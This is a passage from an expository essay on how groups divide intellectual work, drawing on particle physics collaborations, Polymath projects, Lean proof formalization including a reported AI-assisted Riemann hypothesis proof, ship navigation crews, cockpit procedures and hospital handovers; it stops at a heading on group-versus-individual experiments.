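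A loose connector is easy to understand, and many members could have checked it. Their dependence on whoever had installed it was therefore translucent in Wagenknecht's terms, but being able to check the connector did not help until somebody did so. Repeating the measurement with the same timing system could not reveal the fault either, whereas ICARUS had its own timing equipment.

### What a member has to know

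Merz and Sorgner quote ATLAS's own figures from 2021 of 3,000 scientific authors and 1,200 doctoral students. Even the students had studied physics for years before they joined. A decomposition tree could also start with copies of a trained physicist, so general training does not separate the two cases. The difference is what newcomers learn inside ATLAS, which would not fit into 15 minutes. Each institute must contribute a quota of shared work, such as monitoring the detector or maintaining software, so members learn about parts of the experiment that they take for granted in their own analyses.

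The people who divided the detector, and later changed the division, had also followed months of argument about it. Nobody had a complete overview, but the magnet task force could learn enough for its purpose because its members came from all the main subsystems and had instructions not to represent them. Workers on separate branches of a decomposition tree cannot meet like this.

Large collaborations are strong evidence that a group can establish results that no member could establish alone, and that no member has to understand the whole. They are much weaker evidence that small pieces of context are enough. The best support for that claim is that people can use standard programs and summarized measurements without repeating the work behind them, but even those depend on specialists who know which errors to look for. Particle physics may also suit large groups unusually well, because the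 apparatus is too big for a small group and physicists largely agree on what to measure. By contrast, studies of papers and patents suggest that small teams more often open up new lines of research.

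## Collaborative mathematics and computer-checked proof

OPERA's physicists had to trust that somebody had screwed in a connector properly. A mathematician can in principle check every step of a proof herself, but a long proof may take years to read, so epistemic dependence is common in mathematics too. Mathematicians have tried dividing both the search for proofs and the checking of them among many people. Checking is far easier than searching to split into pieces that each require little context.

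### Polymath1 and the hope for many small contributions

On 27 January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers announced on his blog an experiment called the Polymath Project, according to Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). Anyone could follow the discussion and contribute. Gowers knew that large groups could work on some problems, such as the classification of finite simple groups. He was asking about a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks" (quoted in Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*). He hoped that many mathematicians would each add a little.

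The first project, Polymath1, concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about strings of n digits in which every digit is 1, 2 or 3. In a pattern such as 2x1x, x takes each value in turn, giving the three strings 2111, 2212 and 2313. If someone selects a fixed share of all the strings, say one in a thousand, and n is large enough, the selection must contain all three strings of some pattern, whichever strings they choose. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but the proof used difficult tools from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one. He announced success after six weeks, and writing up the proof took about six months.

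Counts of how many people did the work differ. The Mathematical Association of America (2009) reported that more than two dozen people wrote 800 substantive comments. Nielsen counted 23 names beside the notable contributions on the project's timeline, but warned against relying on that figure. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* called the project a bit of a disappointment in this respect, because it came down to six people, all of them professional mathematicians. *The polymath project* (2011), by Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur, analysed the comments and found that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone added something influential, and that leadership mattered.

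Later projects were similarly lopsided. Across five that ended in a publication, the most active tenth of participants typically wrote about 80 percent of the posts. But new ideas did not always come from this group; in Polymath5, occasional participants produced more than their share.

*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compared the research projects with "mini-polymaths", which used the same format for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few people dominated the research discussions much more than the Olympiad ones. This may be because harder problems need people who have followed the whole discussion, though a project that lasts for months will also lose casual participants for other reasons. Kloumann and colleagues also asked graduate students in applied mathematics to pick out the comments that participants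 had marked as highlights. The students found this hard and did only about as well as the best algorithms. A worker who receives a promising idea without the surrounding discussion may likewise be unable to tell that it is promising.

Polymath1 is also one of the successful projects. Several others began with as much enthusiasm and then stalled, and Polymath4, which looked for fast ways to find large primes, achieved only a modest part of its aim.

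### Polymath8 and the production line

Polymath8 divided its work more cleanly. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number, although mathematicians believe it is true even for 2. Zhang had not tried to make the number small, and others soon began to lower it.

His proof uses sets of k numbers called admissible tuples. A tuple is admissible if, for every prime p, its members miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by p. For example, (0, 2, 6) is admissible, but (0, 2, 4) is not, because its members leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 on division by 3, so 3 always divides one of n, n + 2 and n + 4. Zhang showed that if k is large enough, then for infinitely many n, adding n to every member of an admissible tuple produces at least two primes. Those primes can't be further apart than the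 width of the tuple. Anyone who could make the argument work for a smaller k, or find a narrower tuple for the same k, would therefore improve the result.

In Polymath (2014), *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, participants recall how they split into five groups. Two groups improved Zhang's estimates of how primes are distributed, and a third combined those estimates. A fourth turned the result into a value of k, and a fifth searched for narrow tuples of that size. The mathematician Terence Tao, who led the project, compared it to a factory production line. For several weeks the bound fell almost daily:

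| Stage | k | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's paper | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| First reduction of k | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| Better use of the sieve, June 2013 | 34,429 | about 390,000 |
| End of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |

The people looking for tuples needed only the current value of k. Andrew Sutherland, who works outside this part of number theory, joined because he saw that their problem was essentially self-contained. The paper collecting the participants' results ran to 163 pages, and no one had needed to absorb all of it during the research. Andrew Granville, in *Bounded gaps between primes* (2014), thought that without the project there might have been thousands of separate papers, each improving the number in its own way.

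But the project had only a dozen or two active participants, and some of them knew a great deal. Sutherland credited its success partly to a leader who could see the whole picture. Emmanuel Kowalski felt that Polymath was closer to a standard collaboration than to Gowers's original vision, except that anyone could join. He checked the entire paper line by line and found one minor mistake, and the referees found a few more. Kowalski warned that a paper of this length could have serious errors if its authors worked separately and had no strong leader like Tao.

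The participants also took their division of the work from Zhang, whose proof already had these parts. In the autumn of 2013 James Maynard, who was not a participant, found a better way to use the sieve, the step that turns estimates into primes. His method lowered the bound to 600 without the new distribution estimates, which had been the hardest part of both Zhang's work and Polymath's. The participants had been improving each part of an approach that one person then replaced. Tao was reaching similar conclusions independently, which suggests that an overview of the whole problem helped. Maynard joined the second phase, which lowered the bound to 246 after about eight more months.

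### The classification of finite simple groups

Long before blogs existed, mathematicians divided the work on a much larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes a set of symmetries, such as the ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Its proof takes up thousands of pages in articles that many authors wrote over several decades.

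The division of labor in classifying the finite simple groups followed a programme that Daniel Gorenstein set out in 1972 for completing the proof, with specialists taking on different cases. In the early 1980s he announced that the classification was finished. However, the case of the "quasithin" groups depended on a long manuscript that its author never published and that turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a full proof of this case, in two volumes, only in 2004.

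This could happen without anyone making a false calculation. Specialists could check the parts they knew, but each had to take somebody's word that the other parts existed and covered every remaining group. No procedure would have exposed a missing part. Another weakness is that the people who know how the proof fits together are retiring, and few younger mathematicians have learned the methods. Some experts have spent decades writing a shorter and more unified version, partly so that others can still understand the proof after these experts are gone.

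### How a blueprint works

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof step by step. Many mathematicians use one called Lean, together with its shared library, Mathlib. Translating a proof into such a language is called formalization, and groups usually organize it with a blueprint, a document written partly in ordinary mathematical language. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone who understands the proof breaks it into definitions and short lemmas, and records which earlier results each lemma may use. These links form a graph.
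2. Someone writes each statement in Lean and leaves its proof blank.
3. A contributor claims one node of the graph and proves it. She may use the statements it depends on even if nobody has proved them yet.
4. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step. If it accepts the proof, the node changes colour.
5. When contributors have filled in every node, the main theorem rests only on the axioms.

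A small blueprint for the theorem that there are infinitely many primes might have three nodes:

- A: Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor.
- B: No number from 2 to n divides n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n.
- C: For every n there is a prime greater than n. This may use A and B.

Node B doesn't mention primes, so a contributor could prove it without knowing what the project was about. Whoever takes C applies A to n! + 1 to get a prime factor, then uses B to show that this factor must be greater than n. If the blueprint's author had left "greater than 1" out of A, the statement would be false, and whoever took A would be unable to prove it. Lean would also have rejected the step of the worker who divided by a − b and left out the condition that a and b differ, because the step requires a proof of that condition.

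Contributors therefore do not have to trust each other's proofs, but somebody still has to check that the statements mean what people intended. If C said only that some prime exists, Lean would accept a proof of it, but the project would not have proved that there are infinitely many primes. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) stress that only human review guards against such mistakes.

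### Who planned the formalization projects

In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about liquid vector spaces. He thought the theorem was important but was not certain that its difficult proof was right. A group led by Johan Commelin took up this challenge, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and finished in July 2022. Commelin and Patrick Massot developed the blueprint, and Scholze answered questions about the mathematics. Contributors could work on a single lemma because these three had studied how the lemmas fitted together.

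Formalizing the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which is about sets whose sums coincide unusually often, took only about three weeks in late 2023. Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao had just proved the conjecture, so Tao already knew the argument when he organized the formalization. According to Bolan and colleagues, he posted lists of outstanding tasks in an online forum. Volunteers claimed tasks first come, first served, and could give them back if they got stuck. Tao tracked by hand who had claimed each task, which took a lot of his time.

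The Equational Theories Project is better evidence about discovery, because its organizers did not start with a proof. It concerned simple laws about operations that combine two things into a third, such as the commutative law, x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. Averaging two numbers obeys this law but not the associative law, (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z = x ⋄ (y ⋄ z), because (0 ⋄ 0) ⋄ 4 = 2 but 0 ⋄ (0 ⋄ 4) = 1. This shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. The project set out to determine whether each of 4,694 laws implies each of the others, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications.

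More than fifty contributors worked on these implications from September 2024 until 14 April 2025, when they had settled all of them. They didn't need 22 million separate proofs, because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third, and a single counterexample can rule out many implications at once. An exhaustive computer search found 524 small examples that ruled out 96 percent of the false implications. The contributors proved about 600,000 results in Lean, less than 3 percent of the total, and programs outside Lean derived the rest.

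Perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest took several people several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. Nobody could write a blueprint for these in advance, so contributors developed it alongside the proofs, recording the methods that had worked. Progress often came when someone noticed a structural idea that settled a class of questions. A person assigned a single implication would have been less likely to see such an idea.

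The organizers automated the assignment of tasks, but they still had to review definitions, help people who were stuck and create new tasks. Bolan and colleagues compare the organizers to the senior scientists on a large experiment, who need to understand the big picture and much of the detail. Bolan and colleagues wished they had appointed more organizers at the start. With too few reviewers, the project developed its own theory of free magmas, a basic construction for such laws, before anyone realized that Mathlib already had one. Lean's checks did not catch the duplication because duplicated work can still be correct.

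AI systems can now do many of the subtasks. In Tau Ceti, a project described on the Lean website, people direct the work through roadmaps while AI contributors write and review the proofs. This is close to a decomposition tree in which people still divide the problem.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The 1859 Riemann hypothesis states that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper. The code ran to 17 million lines in 175,187 files, or about 97 lines per file.

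No person could have refereed this in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. The volunteers had checked four things:

1. The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
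3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported file. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound.

The first check was possible because people had put the hypothesis into Mathlib more than a year before anyone could prove it, in a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). As a result, no one had to trust Alpöge or Claude to state the theorem correctly. Separately written checkers are also less likely to share a mistake than Maskelyne's pairs of computers were.

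On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves exactly the same theorems and that all six checkers he ran accepted it. Sernau also provided a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Evidently, people can completely rewrite a long proof without risking an unnoticed error if it is cut into pieces that a computer can check.

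Understanding the proof has been slower. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers, with help from several AI systems, and by 22 November his draft had reached 265 pages. It still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it stated in classical terms but whose proofs it left in the Lean code. On 25 November Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that there was still no complete human explanation. For a few days at least, mathematicians could be sure of a theorem although nobody had published a full account of why it was true. The code shows that every step follows from earlier ones, but not how much of the argument Alpöge and Claude had to consider at once to find it.

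### Solving a problem and understanding it

Two months before that proof, 25 Fields medalists objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI could now solve major problems but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a sign that someone had a new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it from a textbook. The medalists feared that a flood of results, each certified true or false, would leave no time for this process.

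Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he argued that mathematicians lie along a spectrum, from those who want to understand things in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand things, and he did not want to tell either group that its attitude was wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of understanding have changed before. He noted that no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, and suggested that a village of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs together.

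Nguyen's comparison is fair but incomplete, because the classification also shows how a community can lose its understanding of a proof when people retire. Lean would preserve the certainty of the result, but not anyone's sense of which ideas in the proof might work elsewhere, which people need to plan the next blueprint. Nobody has to hold an overview of the finished proof just to know whether a statement is true, but bounded context is a much more serious handicap when the aim is to understand the proof.

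### Why proofs divide so well

A formal lemma states exactly what one contributor must prove and others can use, which leaves no room for the kind of misunderstanding Chrysler had with its supplier. Lean also gives a conclusive test of each part, like the click that marks the correct setting on each of Simon's ten dials.

The test allows each worker to be less reliable. Suppose that a blueprint has 1,000 lemmas and that each attempt to prove one succeeds half the time. Without a checker, the chance that all 1,000 first attempts are right is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. With a checker, contributors can repeat the failed attempts and finish after 2,000 attempts on average. Careless workers or unreliable AI models slow the project but do not make the theorem less certain. That is why more than fifty people who mostly did not know each other could settle 22 million questions without trusting one another's proofs.

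Few other problems can be checked this way. An engineer can't state in Lean everything that matters about a bridge, and a proof checker can't confirm that a witness was telling the truth. Even in mathematics, Lean can check a proof only after somebody has chosen what to prove. A lemma that passes the check may still not help prove the theorem, and contributors could prove hundreds of such lemmas before anyone realized they were unhelpful.

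## Group memory: crews, handovers and staff turnover

A volunteer who joins a Lean project halfway through can see from the blueprint which lemmas remain, without asking earlier contributors. Few groups have such a complete record. A ship's crew or a hospital ward keeps some of its knowledge on paper, some in its equipment and some in the heads of its members, who keep leaving. Every worker in a decomposition tree is a newcomer, so how these groups cope with turnover matters for factored cognition.

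### Fixing a ship's position

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist with long experience of navigation, studied the sailors who guided a US Navy helicopter carrier through San Diego harbour, and wrote about them in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). On the open sea one person can navigate alone, but near a port a team of up to ten takes over. Charles Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describes the cycle, which the team usually repeats every three minutes:

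1. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks and read off the bearing of each, meaning its direction in degrees.
2. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship is where the lines meet.
4. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the team periodically compares the result with radar and other readings.

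Nobody has to do any trigonometry, because the plotter sets a long-armed protractor to the reported angle and draws along it, and the chart already contains the surveyors' work. The three-minute interval also saves some arithmetic. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so a ship travelling at one knot, or one nautical mile an hour, covers about 100 yards in three minutes. If two successive positions are 1,000 yards apart, the ship is doing 10 knots.

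Hutchins called this distributed cognition. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh define a cognitive process by how its elements work together, whether or not they are all in one head, so the chart and protractor are part of the process along with the sailors. Whether a chart can literally be part of anyone's thinking is mostly a matter of definition, but it certainly reduces what each sailor has to know. Sailors taking bearings only have to recognize a landmark, read a scale and speak at the right moment. According to Bazerman, no one is aware of everything happening at any moment, although the navigator has an overview of the process from long experience.

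### How the crew catches mistakes

Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that the navigation teams they observed made surprisingly many mistakes, but detected and corrected nearly all of them within the team. The teams catch some of these errors because of how they plot a position. Two lines are enough to fix a position, but the team always draws three, which form a small triangle. A wrong bearing makes the triangle bigger, so the team can see that something is off.

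The rest depends on people who know each other's jobs. Sailors start by taking bearings and move up to recording and plotting, so whoever receives a number has usually done the job that produced it. They also work within sight or hearing of one another. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, adds that the actual division of labour is very different from the official one, because people often help with each other's tasks.

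In one case, a ship was directly west of its harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by 16:00. He measured how far the ship could travel in four hours and marked that distance from the harbour. A more experienced sailor who was watching saw at once that this was wrong. If the ship was 10 miles out and travelling at 10 knots, the novice's mark would be 40 miles out, and the ship would get back at 19:00. The right method is to set aside the hour needed to return from the present position and spend half of the remaining three hours going west. The ship would then turn round at 13:30, 25 miles out, and get back at 16:00.

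Seifert and Hutchins list four things a person needs to detect an error: access to it, knowledge of the process, attention, and a suitable perspective. The sailors taking bearings often lacked a suitable perspective. They treated a bearing as three digits to read out, and missed implausible readings that they would have recognized if they had thought of them as directions. Seifert and Hutchins suggested giving them a compass display that showed the full circle. Attention was also scarce, since a heavy workload causes more mistakes and leaves less time to notice them. Some ships therefore had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who did none of the calculations and only watched for errors.

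Copies of one person in a decomposition tree would know enough to check each other's work, but they could not see the work done on other branches. They would also tend to approach a problem in the same way.

### A division of labour nobody designed

While the carrier was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled its gyrocompass. This instrument knows true north, so to speak, and lets the sailors read a landmark's true bearing directly. Without it they could measure only relative bearings, the angles between the landmarks and the ship's bow, and somebody had to convert them:

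true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing.

The heading now came from a magnetic compass, so it had to be corrected for deviation (the ship's own magnetism) and variation (the difference between magnetic and true north). Suppose the heading is 45°, the deviation 2° and the variation 14°, and the three landmarks are at 30°, 95° and 310° from the bow. Working out each bearing from scratch takes three additions, or nine for a complete fix. But the heading, deviation and variation are the same for all three landmarks. A team that adds them once gets a true heading of 61°, and needs only one more addition per landmark to get 91°, 156° and 11° (371° less a full circle). That takes five additions in all, and one person can do the first two and another the rest.

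The team eventually settled into a stable arrangement that used this shortcut. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes the search for that arrangement as rather chaotic. Some of the changes were deliberate, but he argues that the division of mental work arose because each person adapted to what seemed required of him at the time. In his view, the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did.

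This is some of the best evidence that a group can find a new division of work without a planner, but it is a single case and the conditions were favourable. The two men who did the arithmetic stood near each other, and each could hear which numbers the other needed. They had the same training and could try a new arrangement at every fix. Marengo and Dosi's two teams also adapted to their immediate circumstances, but they got stuck because neither could improve the product by changing only its own part. The ship's crew could have settled on a poor arrangement in the same way.

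### Speeds on cards and dials

Hutchins also studied airline pilots. An airliner must slow down to land, but its wings lose lift at low speed unless the crew extends the slats and flaps, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing. The minimum safe speed for each setting depends on the plane's weight. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins explains how crews of the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, keep track of these speeds.

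About half an hour before landing, while the pilots still have time, one of them reads the plane's weight from an instrument, for example 121,600 pounds, and opens a booklet to the card for 122,000. The card gives 227 knots for the bare wing, 177 with the slats extended, and so on down to a landing speed of 128. The pilot reads the speeds aloud, and both pilots slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Later, when the needle approaches a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting, so neither pilot has to remember the speeds.

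The markers replaced remembering and comparing numbers with a simpler task, seeing whether a needle was close to a marker. Hutchins did not think they improved the pilots' memories. Pilots also found a use the designers hadn't intended. The marker for the target speed is about ten knots wide at its base, so if the needle points anywhere within that base, the plane is within five knots of the target.

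The speeds end up on the card, on two dials and perhaps in both pilots' memories, and the pilots compare these before landing. But all the copies come from one card, so if a pilot chose the wrong card, the copies will match and still be wrong. The pilots have some protection against this error because the card normally sits just below the instrument showing the plane's actual weight, which they can compare with the weight printed on the card.

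Hutchins based his stylized account on an airline's manual and more than 100 flights he took as an observer. He never saw a crew forget to set the speeds, but he acknowledged that crews sometimes do and that this can be fatal. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* argues that his approach improves on studies of individual pilots but still falls short of describing the cockpit as a system.

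Helena Miton and Joshua Jackson have collected many other techniques of this kind. *How Technology Can Evolve Without Overwhelming Our Brainpower* (Harrison 2025) reports their example of Boeing's Flying Fortress, a bomber that crashed at a 1935 army competition although its pilot was very experienced and nothing was mechanically wrong. The army gave later crews a checklist, and they flew 1.8 million miles without an accident. Those crews also knew about the crash, which may have made them more careful. Air traffic controllers overlap their shifts so that those leaving can explain the situation to their replacements. Other techniques limit the information people receive, such as the ban on unnecessary conversation during a landing.

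Miton and Jackson argue that these techniques let technology become more complicated, which creates a need for more such techniques. They reduce how much each person has to think about but increase how much the group has to coordinate. When Google tried to do without middle managers in 2002, programmers took their questions and disputes to Larry Page, and the company soon brought the managers back. Miton says such arrangements are easy to describe but hard to measure, so nobody can yet say how much mental work a checklist saves compared with an overlapping shift.

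### Who knows what

Groups also rely on members' memory of who knows what, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner called transactive memory. Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, some in groups and some alone. A week later everyone worked in groups of three, either with the partners they had trained with or, if they had trained alone, with new ones. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Videotapes suggested that this was mainly because they had developed a transactive memory. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that laboratory and field studies since then have consistently linked such memory to better performance.

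Training together might also help simply because people get to know and like each other. In 2000 Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky separated the two explanations. They trained people alone, then gave some groups written information about each member's skills. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together, so written information could replace shared experience, at least for three people working on a radio.

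Identical copies in a decomposition tree have the same skills but have seen different things. A useful directory would therefore list which worker had read which document or tried which approach, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

### Do organizations forget?

Manufacturers usually need less labour per unit as they gain experience. Economists measure forgetting by assuming that some of this experience disappears each month. If a factory keeps a fraction λ of its experience and adds its monthly output q, then

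new experience = λ × old experience + q.

With steady output, experience can never exceed q/(1 − λ), however long the factory has been running. Two well-known studies arrived at very different values of λ:

| Study | Kept after a month | Kept after a year | Most experience a factory can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) | about 75% | 3% | 4 months' output |
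| Lockheed L-1011 airliner (Benkard, 2000) | about 96% | 61% | 25 months' output |

Sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship of the Second World War, in four years (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). At the rate of forgetting in the first study, a yard that stopped for a year would have had to relearn almost everything.

That result has not held up. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used National Archives records that also showed which products each yard was making, and found much less forgetting, possibly none. The product mix matters because a yard that starts building an unfamiliar ship will need more labour even if its workers remember everything about the old one. The 1990 study also found that hiring and firing did not explain the changes in productivity, which is hard to reconcile with the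 idea that knowledge was leaving with the workers.

The Lockheed estimate rests on a period in the 1970s when production slowed and labour per plane went up. Benkard allowed for the introduction of a new version of the plane, but a slowdown can also raise costs without any forgetting, for example by disrupting parts deliveries. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes how two economists who had worked on the costs of the MD-80, the plane in Hutchins's study, asked whether assembly-line workers really forget when production slows or whether other disruptions are to blame. A figure like 39 percent a year is therefore better read as the effect of a slowdown than as a measurement of lost knowledge.

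### The recipe for Fogbank

The United States lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee produced it until the 1980s. The government needed more Fogbank when it decided to refurbish the W76 warhead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The problem added $69 million to the cost of the programme and delayed it by at least a year.

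Better records would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that engineers rebuilt the process and still got material that was not good enough. The finished material needed an impurity that one of the original ingredients had contained, and a modern cleaning method removed it. The original workers had made good Fogbank for years partly by luck. They didn't know the impurity was needed, so even a complete record of what they knew would not have included that fact.

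The engineers recovered the process by comparing what remained of the old records with their own chemical tests. They could do this because they had a standard that the finished material had to meet. A group that inherits a method of judgment, such as how to pick promising research questions, may have no such standard for detecting that part of the method is missing.

### Can a program's theory be written down?

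The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that documents always leave out something essential. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he used "theory" to mean an ability. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how it relates to the work it supports and why each part is as it is, and they can see how best to change it.

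Naur's argument that this can't be written down concerns the last of these. To change a program well, a programmer has to see that a new requirement resembles something the program already does. He held that no set of rules can specify in advance which resemblances will matter, just as nobody can write rules for recognizing a face or a tune.

Naur supported this with the case of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. A second group wanted to extend it, and received the full code, the documentation, notes on the design and personal advice from the group that wrote it. They still proposed several major changes as patches that would have spoiled the design, although the documentation discussed at length the features they could have used instead. The first group spotted these mistakes immediately and found simple solutions within the existing structure.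 Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first group's help, Naur could still make out the original structure, but additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, and that nobody can revive the theory from documents alone, so he recommended starting again. His evidence doesn't support so absolute a conclusion. He described only two cases, both from memory and without measurements, and the second group may have been less skilled or more rushed. Programmers do take over unfamiliar code and sometimes improve it. Still, that group's case shows that people can have an explanation and fail to use it, so longer documents may not fix bad handovers.

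### Handing over patients

Hospitals provide a much larger test. Doctors hand over their patients at the end of every shift, and the next doctor may never have met them. A programme called I-PASS gives both the written and the spoken handover a fixed order:

- Illness severity
- Patient summary
- Action list
- Situation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might happen and what to do about it
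- Synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back

Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS for trainee doctors in the children's departments of nine North American hospitals and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. They compared six months before the change with six months after it, across 10,740 admissions. Nurses searched for possible errors, and doctors classified them without knowing which period each case came from.

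| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that could not have been prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent, or about one fewer case of harm for every 71 admissions. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, so the improvement did not come from doctors talking for longer.

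The study had no control group, so the hospitals might have improved anyway. The third row makes this somewhat less likely, because a general change, such as healthier patients, should have reduced unpreventable harm too. Only six of the nine hospitals had a significant fall in errors. The programme combined documents with training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show how much the written part achieved by itself.

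I-PASS and Naur's compiler seem to point in opposite directions because the newcomers lacked different things. An incoming doctor already knows medicine and needs the state of a particular patient, which fits into a few lines. She can also examine the patient if the notes seem wrong. Naur's second group had the full state of the program but didn't understand why its parts belonged together. Documents record state well, but it is still disputed whether they can convey that kind of understanding, often called tacit knowledge. The impurity that the Fogbank workers never noticed suggests that some of this knowledge isn't in anyone's head to begin with.

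### Notes for a worker with 15 minutes

Like the incoming doctor, a worker in Ought's tree has a general education but no knowledge of the case. If a handover takes as long as one on the wards, it uses 2.5 of the worker's 15 minutes, or a sixth. That is manageable for one patient, but a long piece of reasoning may pass through many workers, as it did in Ought's relay programming experiment.

Suppose that workers take turns on a problem for 15 minutes each, and that each reads all the earlier notes and leaves a new one that takes one minute to read. The first worker has 15 minutes to work on the problem, the second has 14, and the sixteenth has time only to read. Even if writing the notes takes no time, together they can do no more than 15 + 14 + … + 1 = 120 minutes of work. To go further, somebody has to shorten the notes and guess what later workers will need. De Prony's mathematicians could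 prove that seven numbers were enough, but the guess is hard when the problem is open-ended. The second group of compiler programmers, for example, overlooked the relevant passages even though they had all the material.

Notes also go out of date. *NavHarness* (2026) describes AI agents that navigate buildings and leave notes for later agents. The agents are told to report what they were looking for, whether they found it and which searches failed, and that earlier notes may be wrong. In some runs, agents identified stale notes, or rejected a stored route and navigated by sight. These examples were chosen to illustrate behaviour, including failures, so they do not show how often agents catch a bad note. But the agents, like the doctor at the bedside, could check the notes by looking around them. A worker who receives only a question and a summary can check the summary only against what she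 already believes.

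## Groups against individuals in problem-solving experiments

It is hard to say how much Hutchins's navigation crews gained from working together, because nobody has compared them with the same sailors working separately to bring the same ship into harbour. Psychologists have made this kind of comparison in laboratories for about a century. They give some people a problem to solve as a group and others the same problem to solve alone, then calculate what the people working alone could have achieved if someone had combined their results perfectly.

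### What a group could achieve

If one person can pull 100 kilograms and a group of four pulls 105, the group has beaten the individual and still done badly. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, use a made-up example like this to introduce process loss, the gap between what a group's members could achieve together and what the group achieves. What they could achieve depends on the task. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner distinguished several types, including these:

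| Type of task | Example | What the group could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Pulling a weight | The sum of what the members can do |
| Disjunctive | Solving a puzzle | As much as the best member |
| Conjunctive | Climbing a mountain roped together | As much as the weakest member |

A decomposition tree can contain all three. Workers who search different documents add to each other's results, workers who attempt the same lemma need only one success, and a worker who combines several answers may need all of them to be right.

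Some process losses come from motivation, since people try less hard when nobody can tell how much each person contributed. Others come from coordination. Groups that think up ideas aloud rarely produce as many as the same number of people writing lists in separate rooms, mainly because only one person can speak at a time.

### The Lorge–Solomon baseline

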